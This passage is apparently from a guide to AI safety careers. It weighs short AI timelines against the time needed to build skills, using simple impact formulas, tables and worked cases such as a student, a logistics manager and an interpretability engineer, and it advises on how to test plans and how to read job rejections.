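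By contrast, a student who has just started university may not have graduated by 2029. Someone who has spent ten years rising through a government might be 10 or even 100 times as useful as a new graduate, so it could be better for the student to bet on the second scenario and accept the risk of being too late. Todd's figures are guesses, as was Ngo's similar one.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) complicates the first argument. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good, and the note estimates that this future would be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable if AI research became fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027. Work aimed at 2027 would therefore have to reduce the risk of takeover by 30 to 50 per cent more than work aimed at 2035 to do as much good. According to the note, experienced researchers and policymakers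 who can start immediately may well meet that standard, but funders probably don't. The note also says that its estimate could easily have been different on another day.

### The best year to be useful

Todd suggested that people aim for the year in which their rising ability to help crosses the falling leverage of work on AI. He didn't define this further, and where two curves cross depends on the units. A more precise version is to say that a person's impact at time t is

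I(t) = A(t) × L(t)

where A is ability and L is leverage, the good that each unit of ability does at that time. Leverage includes the chance that it is already too late. Impact grows as long as ability rises by a larger percentage each year than leverage falls, and it peaks when the two percentages are equal.

Suppose a newcomer starts with an ability of 1 and gains 1 a year, so A = 1 + t. Ability grows at a rate of 100 per cent a year at first, but only 20 per cent by year 4, when it has reached 5. If leverage falls at a continuous rate of 20 per cent a year, the best moment is year 4. If it falls at 40 per cent, the best moment comes when 1/(1 + t) = 0.4, which is after a year and a half. Someone who starts with an ability of 10 and also gains 1 a year improves by only 10 per cent in the first year. Leverage falls faster than that at either rate, so the best moment is now.

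| Years from now | Newcomer, leverage falls 20% a year | Newcomer, leverage falls 40% a year | Experienced person, leverage falls 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.85 | 1.37 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 1.01 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 0.20 | 2.7 |

The exact year matters little if leverage falls by 20 per cent a year, since a newcomer who aims for year 3 or year 5 loses about 2 per cent of the possible impact. Misjudging how fast leverage falls reduces impact more, especially for people who wait too long. A newcomer who plans for year 4 loses 26 per cent if the true rate is 40 per cent, while one who plans for a year and a half loses 18 per cent if the true rate is 20 per cent. The earlier date is therefore safer for people who can't decide between the two rates.

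Forecasts give a rough idea of the rate. Ord thinks there is about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, which works out at 4.5 per cent a year. If leverage fell only for that reason, the newcomer's best moment would be more than 20 years away. Lifland and colleagues give a chance for the 14 months to the end of 2027 that works out at 38 to 92 per cent a year. If people can no longer help once AI can do all white-collar work, the best moment is between one and 20 months away. Both calculations leave out the fall in leverage as more people join the field, which Ord thinks sometimes matters more than the risk of being too late.

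The answer also depends on how fast ability grows, and Todd's range of 10 to 100 times is wide enough to reverse the advice. Becoming 10 times as useful in ten years means growing at a steady 23 per cent a year, and becoming 100 times as useful means 46 per cent. If leverage falls by 40 per cent a year, someone growing at the lower rate should start now, while someone growing at the higher rate should keep building ability for as long as that growth lasts.

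### Learning on the job

The formula values a single moment, but people work for years and have some impact while they learn. Suppose someone trains full time, with no impact, and then works. If they stop learning when they start work, the best length of training is still four years at 20 per cent and a year and a half at 40 per cent. If they go on learning at a fraction s of their training speed, and leverage falls at a rate k, the best number of years of training, T, is given by

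1 + T = (1 − s)/k

Someone who learns half as fast at work as in training should therefore train for a year and a half at 20 per cent, and for three months at 40 per cent. Someone who learns as fast at work shouldn't train separately at all. This assumes that somebody will hire them at their current ability, and getting hired is often the hardest part.

The formula also assumes that ability grows smoothly, although half a law degree may be worth very little. And it assumes that leverage only falls over time, but the most important decisions about AI may still be some years away.

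In an EA Forum post, tlevin (2026) allows for that last possibility with the example of someone considering a master's in public policy. The degree would take all of 2027 and 2028 and make them 40 per cent more useful in each year after that until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, they can work for seven years without the degree or five with it. The two plans are then equally useful, because 5 × 1.4 = 7.

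But tlevin thinks people should ask when the most important decisions will be made. Greenblatt roughly put 15 per cent of the total importance before 2029, 25 per cent in 2029–32, 20 per cent in 2033–36 and the rest later, when the degree no longer matters. On these figures, taking the degree now scores 63 points and skipping it scores 60, because the student misses the first 15 points but gets 40 per cent more from the next 45.

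Finally, tlevin gives work before 2029 three times the leverage of work between 2029 and 2036, and work after 2036 a third as much. The shares become 44, 24, 19 and 13 per cent, and the degree loses by 60 to 87, so it would have to double the student's yearly usefulness to break even. These weights come from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey, and tlevin says they could be totally wrong. tlevin is on a four-year leave from a master's course and probably won't go back.

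### Broad and narrow skills when time is short

Short horizons favour skills that people already have, whether general or specific. The hospital software manager can apply for jobs this month with her general skills. A chip designer with ten years' experience can advise officials on AI hardware just as soon, with knowledge that few other people have. Graduates who start a four-year management scheme or a five-year interpretability doctorate may not finish in time. In the earlier comparison of a specialist and a generalist, too, how useful each was from the start mattered most over two years.

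Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic, made a similar point about academic careers in a talk at Stanford in June 2026. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026), he said that if AGI arrives within three years, the usual route from doctorate to permanent post is no longer safe. He added that a single prompt to a new model might soon surpass two years of a researcher's work, and advised choosing research that benefits as computing power grows.

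Ord is more willing to defend long projects. He says doctorates, major career changes and new organisations can produce good results after several years. If a five-year project has a one in five chance of being too late, it keeps 80 per cent of its expected value, before allowing for the field becoming less neglected. He guesses that when someone's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after they consider them.

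When AGI arrives also affects which knowledge is worth having. tlevin argues that if AGI comes by 2029, we probably already know which companies will build it and which politicians will be in charge. Someone who knows those companies or politicians well can use that knowledge now. Ord points out that by 2035 there may be different leading companies, different technology and a president nobody expects. People betting on the later date therefore have more reason to learn skills that would stay useful after such changes, such as managing people or negotiating.

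Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, recommends the shortest planning horizon. He thinks most non-technical people in AI safety should switch to work that could produce results within 6 to 12 months. They could press AI companies to slow down or pause, lobby California's government to make them do so, or prepare to lobby in Washington if a much more serious AI incident occurs. All three depend on contacts and political judgement, which few people can acquire in six months.

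### Fast learners and rushed moves

Some junior people may not need ten years to become useful. Todd says many people have made dramatic career changes within months, and Kairos reports that the most promising people in its programmes start useful work in five to nine months. In CBMM's online version of his talk *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, Sohl-Dickstein tells listeners they have immense leverage because AI's growth is still at an early stage.

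Suppose a junior gains 3 units of ability a year instead of 1, while leverage falls at 40 per cent a year. After one year their impact is 2.7, about twice the most that the slower newcomer ever reaches. So a short timeline doesn't necessarily make it too late for a quick learner. Learning this fast is most plausible in jobs where a mentor can correct mistakes every week, such as running experiments or organising a fellowship. It is less plausible where progress depends on a minister's trust, which a junior can't earn three times as fast just by being keen.

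Urgency can also push people into jobs that don't suit them. If leverage falls at 40 per cent a year, someone who spends another six months looking for a job loses 18 per cent of their impact. The search is still worthwhile if it leads to a job in which they are at least 22 per cent more useful. At 20 per cent a year, they need to be only about 11 per cent more useful. Differences in fit can easily be larger than that, and someone who burns out after a few months, as Karnofsky has seen people do, loses much more.

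Advice that is right for the field as a whole can be wrong for a particular person in it. A good fellowship manager who follows Jurkovic's advice and leaves to lobby in California may turn out to be a mediocre lobbyist. If AGI comes in 2028, they may have contributed little to the campaign. If it comes in 2034, the fellowship will also have lost several years of their work.

### How the advice on training changed

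80,000 Hours changed its strategy in 2025. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff had expected five years earlier. It announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, and would do little or no new research on careers in other areas. It suggested that readers check whether their plans matched their own timelines and consider shortening their "impact-payoff horizons", but it set no limit on how long people should train.

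One reader, who worked on AI full time, thought there was too much uncertainty about which problem mattered most for the charity to commit to one. A new staff member replied that the change could be a mistake, perhaps by "eating the seed corn", but was glad that the charity was acting on its beliefs. Individuals face a similar danger if they rely on the skills they have and stop learning new ones.

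By May 2026 the advice had become more specific. Todd now suggests taking a crash course in the field, then asking people at possible employers how to be ready for a job there in three months. He then suggests applying for jobs and for fellowships lasting three months to two years, and using any spare time to produce a piece of work that employers can see. 80,000 Hours also recommends Matt Beard's guide to making the whole move in three months.

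In early 2024, the charity told most young people to put career capital first. Todd still thinks younger people should usually plan for the second scenario, but he now thinks they should try to enter the field before training for longer. If they get no offers, he suggests spending one or two years learning a useful skill wherever they can, whether at a start-up, in a government department or in an unrelated cause. The hospital software manager could therefore apply now and, if nobody hires her, keep learning in her present job.

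## Testing, committing and changing course

Before the hospital software manager sends her first application, she should decide how long to keep trying and what would change her mind. Both are harder to judge fairly after a run of rejections. A plan for the next few months can be short:

1. Choose one main aptitude and two or three roles that use it.
2. List the tasks those roles share.
3. Find the missing skill or knowledge of the field.
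4. Try a small piece of real work.
5. Set a date, and write down what would have to happen by then for the plan to change.

Her main aptitude is organisation building, which research managers, fellowship programme managers and chiefs of staff all use. All three plan other people's work, help with hiring and notice early when a project is slipping. She already does these things, so more practice at the software firm would add little, but she lacks context on AI safety. Reading one safety paper a week and discussing it with a researcher will prepare her better for all three roles, so she should do that before learning anything that only one of them requires.

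The worksheet *Reflect on Your Career Aptitudes (Exercise)* ends with two prompts that are useful for the fourth step. One is to list low-effort tests that readers could do within a few weeks, and the other is to name people they could realistically ask for advice.

### Todd's steps into the field

Todd recommends starting with a crash course made up of 11 core readings on AI and a BlueDot course. People then choose a broad type of work: operations and organisation building, communications and policy, or technical research. After that, he suggests they ask possible employers how someone with their skills could help and what three months of preparation should include, apply widely, and produce a piece of work to show.

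Asking employers is the most useful step, because general advice has to cover very different jobs. The 38 leaders in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) mentioned BlueDot's courses most often as preparation, followed by the Talos Fellowship, which trains people for European AI policy, and MATS. They recommended start-ups for experience in operations and engineering, and strongly urged applicants to publish their work. But one professional with ten years' experience in product development, interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, was told to build something to show initiative and then found that nobody could say what kind of project would count. Applicants can reduce this uncertainty by describing two possible projects to a hiring manager and asking which would be more convincing.

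The applicant should also have run the project. The hiring managers in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* most wanted people who could lead work independently, and would accept a few impressive projects as evidence instead of years of experience.

### Signs of being on track

Karnofsky gave signs of progress for each of his aptitudes and, for some, roughly how long those signs should take to appear. The quicker tests in the last column are suggestions, except the research test, which comes from Nanda's *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025).

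| Aptitude | Karnofsky's signs | His period | Quicker test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation building | Raises, promotions and good reviews; impressive colleagues who would give a glowing reference | None given | Run a six-week project for a safety organisation and ask for a reference |
| Political and bureaucratic | Fast promotion by the institution's own standards, in work that feels sustainable | None given | Do an internship, or write a brief and ask an official what is missing |
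| Independent research | Regular output; new and important points that several well-informed people accept; useful contacts | One year full time, or two to three years at a day a week | Spend two to four weeks on projects of one to five days each |
| Communication | Success by the ordinary standards of the job, or a growing audience | Two to three years | Explain one idea to ten people from the audience and ask them to explain it back |
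| Community building | At least ten regular members, including a handful of very promising people | One to three years, full or part time | Hold three events and count who comes back |
| Entrepreneurship | Sound finances, no clear disasters and good recruits | The first couple of years | Find one customer or donor who will pay for a small version |

Karnofsky uses the same signs for software engineering and information security as for organisation building, and he uses the same signs for academia as for politics. He called his period for research a very rough guess, and it applies to people who are an excellent fit. He counts this period from when people first set time aside, even if they produce nothing for months, because persisting without a boss is often the hardest part.

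Some of these periods would end after the dates in the shortest forecasts. Someone who starts building an audience in January 2027 would get a clear answer in 2029 or 2030. But Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and OpenAI is aiming for an automated one by March 2028. A year of independent research started at the same time would end two months before OpenAI's date.

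The quicker tests can show whether people like the work and can do a basic version of it, but they are much worse at predicting how good someone will become. Three successful events don't prove that a group will still exist in two years. Nanda thinks beginners should mostly ignore research taste at first because it develops slowly. A good result is therefore a reason to spend another few months on the aptitude and then try a harder test.

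### How to read rejections

Applications are also a test, but a single rejection means little. Many candidates aren't told why they were rejected, according to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, so they can't tell whether they lacked a skill or the timing was bad. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that even similar fellowships, such as Astra and MATS, may have different criteria, so someone who is wrong for one could be right for the other.

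Suppose well-suited applicants get an interview from one application in ten, and badly suited applicants from one in fifty. The chance of getting no interviews from ten applications is 35 per cent for the first group (0.9¹⁰) and 82 per cent for the second (0.98¹⁰). After ten applications without an interview, someone who first thought they were equally likely to be in either group should still see a 30 per cent chance that they are well suited. After 30, that chance falls to 7 per cent.

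This assumes each application is a separate test. If all 30 contain the same unconvincing paragraph, that paragraph may be the problem, so applicants should ask someone in the field to read an early application.

Interviews and work tests are a better guide to whether to keep applying than the number of rejections. In *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025), Jim Chapman, an urban planning consultant with 30 years' experience, describes moving into AI safety in his late fifties. He sent 24 applications in 2024 and 27 in the first four months of 2025, and received 50 rejections. But the 2025 applications led to seven work tests and interviews with five organisations, and in June he became operations director at MATS. If he had given up after 40 rejections, he would probably have stopped a few months before getting the job.

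Where a plan fails suggests what to change. People who did badly in the short test, or hated it, should consider another aptitude. If the test went well but nobody offers an interview, they may need more context, a reference from someone in the field or a different role. People who keep reaching final rounds are probably close to an offer and should change very little.

### A student choosing between policy and research

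A second-year economics student wants to work on AI safety but can't choose between policy and research. She doesn't have to choose yet, because both use the ability to answer messy questions and explain the answers. She picks three roles: think-tank analyst, research assistant in AI governance, and researcher on a government team that tests AI models. In all three she would read technical papers, weigh incomplete evidence and write for people who have to make a decision. She knows little about how government works, and for the third role she would also need to program much better.

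Her first test takes four weekends in January and February. She spends two writing a short brief on a bill that politicians are debating, and asks a policy adviser what they would cut. She spends the other two repeating a small published experiment on an AI model, and asks a doctoral student to look for mistakes. She gives both projects the same number of hours, so that she doesn't do better at one just because she was already keener on it.

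The adviser says half the brief is usable, and she rewrites the rest the same evening. The experiment works, but she is relieved when it is over. She decides to apply for policy internships for the summer of 2027 and to keep taking statistics courses, which would help in any of the three roles.

Internships are a sensible next step because policy employers often expect direct government experience. Places may also be easier to get than they seem. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that at least a few policy fellowships left places empty despite plenty of applications, possibly because too few applicants met the basic requirements. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky warns that government work probably takes a long time to have much impact, so her plan depends on one of Todd's slower scenarios coming true.

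She sets two dates. If she has no internship by the end of April, she will look for a summer research project and try policy again in the autumn. If she gets one, she will review the plan at the end of September. She will switch to research if her supervisor wouldn't recommend her for a policy job, or if she enjoyed only the days she spent on data.

### A programme manager with 15 years in logistics

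A programme manager has spent 15 years opening warehouses and reorganising delivery networks. His main aptitude is organisation building, and he is considering three roles: head of operations at a safety nonprofit, manager of a fellowship, and operations manager at a larger research institute. All three involve budgets, suppliers, schedules and staff, which he knows well.

His three roles are mostly what *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* calls "soft" operations, where employers usually want people who know the field. He therefore needs knowledge of the field and someone in AI safety who has seen him work.

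Chapman was in a similar position. He realised that the main skills he offered MATS were ones he had before he considered changing career. During his search he had learned about the field and met people who could vouch for him. Three of his references came from that period, and only one from his long career in planning.

Chapman's search would be hard to copy in full. By the end of 2024 he had spent about 740 hours on it, including about 126 on podcasts. At eight hours a week, the same search would take the logistics manager 92 weeks. All three of the new references came from contract work and a programme for people starting AI safety organisations, which together took about 155 hours, so the logistics manager should start with something similar. He will still need to meet people, since Chapman learned about that programme at a conference.

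The logistics manager takes a BlueDot course in January. For his first test, he looks for a six-week contract, one day a week, to plan a nonprofit's workshop or set up its budget. A reader of Marais's post suggested that organisations offer more such short contracts, because both sides can find out whether they suit each other without much commitment. If nobody will pay him, he will volunteer for up to 40 hours and then stop. The Generator Residency is a poor match for him because it is meant for early-career generalists.

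The contract goes well, and the client agrees to be a reference. He decides to keep his job and send 30 applications by the end of July 2027, mainly to organisations large enough to have someone who can check his early decisions. He will continue if he gets at least two interviews. If he gets just one, he will ask that employer what he lacked and allow himself two more months. If he gets none, he will apply for purchasing and finance jobs, where employers ask for less context, or stay in logistics and donate.

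Donating could be the better choice for some people. One reader told Chapman that, given his age and experience, he would do more good by earning and giving than by searching for years. Chapman accepted that this might be true, but he was tired of his old work and wanted to be personally involved. The argument is weaker for the logistics manager, who probably has more working years left to make up for the time spent searching if he moves successfully.

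### An engineer drawn to one research agenda

A machine-learning engineer who plans to spend the next five years reverse-engineering AI models with sparse autoencoders could end up with few potential employers, because teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from that agenda.

The broader aptitude is running experiments on AI models, and the engineer already has most of it. 80,000 Hours says strong software engineers could apply immediately for jobs contributing to experimental safety research, even without a machine learning background. The engineer chooses three roles: interpretability researcher, engineer on a team that monitors models for bad behaviour, and investigator of why models misbehave.

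According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team now works on both monitoring and investigation, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can't catch every problem by reading their output. All three roles involve studying a model's internal activity, so the engineer's narrow interest is a useful start. *Advice for entering AI safety research* suggests considering related work in this way. It places four clusters of safety research at the corners of a square, with many connections between neighbouring clusters and few across the diagonals.

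The engineer mainly lacks research judgement. Nanda warns that beginners often become convinced of a research direction before they have learned to recognise bad ideas. He thinks being wrong once or twice can be a good lesson, and being wrong wastes much less time in a five-day project than in a five-year plan.

In February the engineer does four projects of up to five days each, two on reverse-engineering and two on monitoring. In each, the engineer compares sparse autoencoders with the simplest method that might do the same job. The engineer also adopts some of Nanda's rules, changing approach after two hours of learning nothing, considering another problem after two or three dead ends, and spending at least an hour afterwards working out what went wrong.

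Meanwhile, the engineer applies for all three roles and decides to take the best offer from a team with a good mentor. The engineer will treat sparse autoencoders as one tool among several, and will stop specialising in them at the end of March if simpler methods have done at least as well in all four projects.

If autoencoders instead reveal something important that the simpler methods missed, a researcher with no stake in them finds the result useful, and a funder offers a year's salary, the engineer would have good reason to change plans and commit to the agenda. Another capable person may be more useful there now that two large teams have cut back.

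### Warning signs

Plans to build broad aptitudes often fail slowly, because people can keep improving at their jobs for years without getting any closer to AI safety. One sign is that they can't name a current vacancy they would want. Every few months, they could take a real job advertisement and mark the tasks they have done since they last checked. If the total number of marked tasks never rises, they should ask for different work or find another employer.

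Others have a role in mind but never learn the field. They get good references from their current employer but fail at the first stage of every application, or they can't explain which safety organisations' plans they find convincing and why. More professional experience is unlikely to help them much. A course and a small project with someone in the field would probably help more.

Collecting credentials can undermine either plan. The warning sign is that each course a person takes leads only to another, and nobody has yet used their work. Credentials can also lose value. Interviews for *AI safety is maturing* suggested that employers once took fellowships connected with effective altruism as evidence of a generalist's values and basic knowledge, but now interpret them less consistently. Before signing up for another programme, applicants can ask a hiring manager whether completing it would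 affect a hiring decision.

People on a specific path may train for a shortage that has already passed, because public information is often old. In spring 2026, the most comprehensive public account of AI governance hiring that *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* could find was from 2023. In technical research, demand was moving towards more senior people while fellowships kept producing junior ones. A good check is to ask three people who finished the same training six months ago what they are doing now. If all three are still looking for work or have started another fellowship, the shortage may now be elsewhere.

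A career plan can also depend on a single employer. If someone follows only one organisation's vacancies, learns its tools and knows nobody elsewhere, a hiring freeze or change of strategy could suddenly end the plan. Applying early to a second organisation would give them time to learn whatever it requires.
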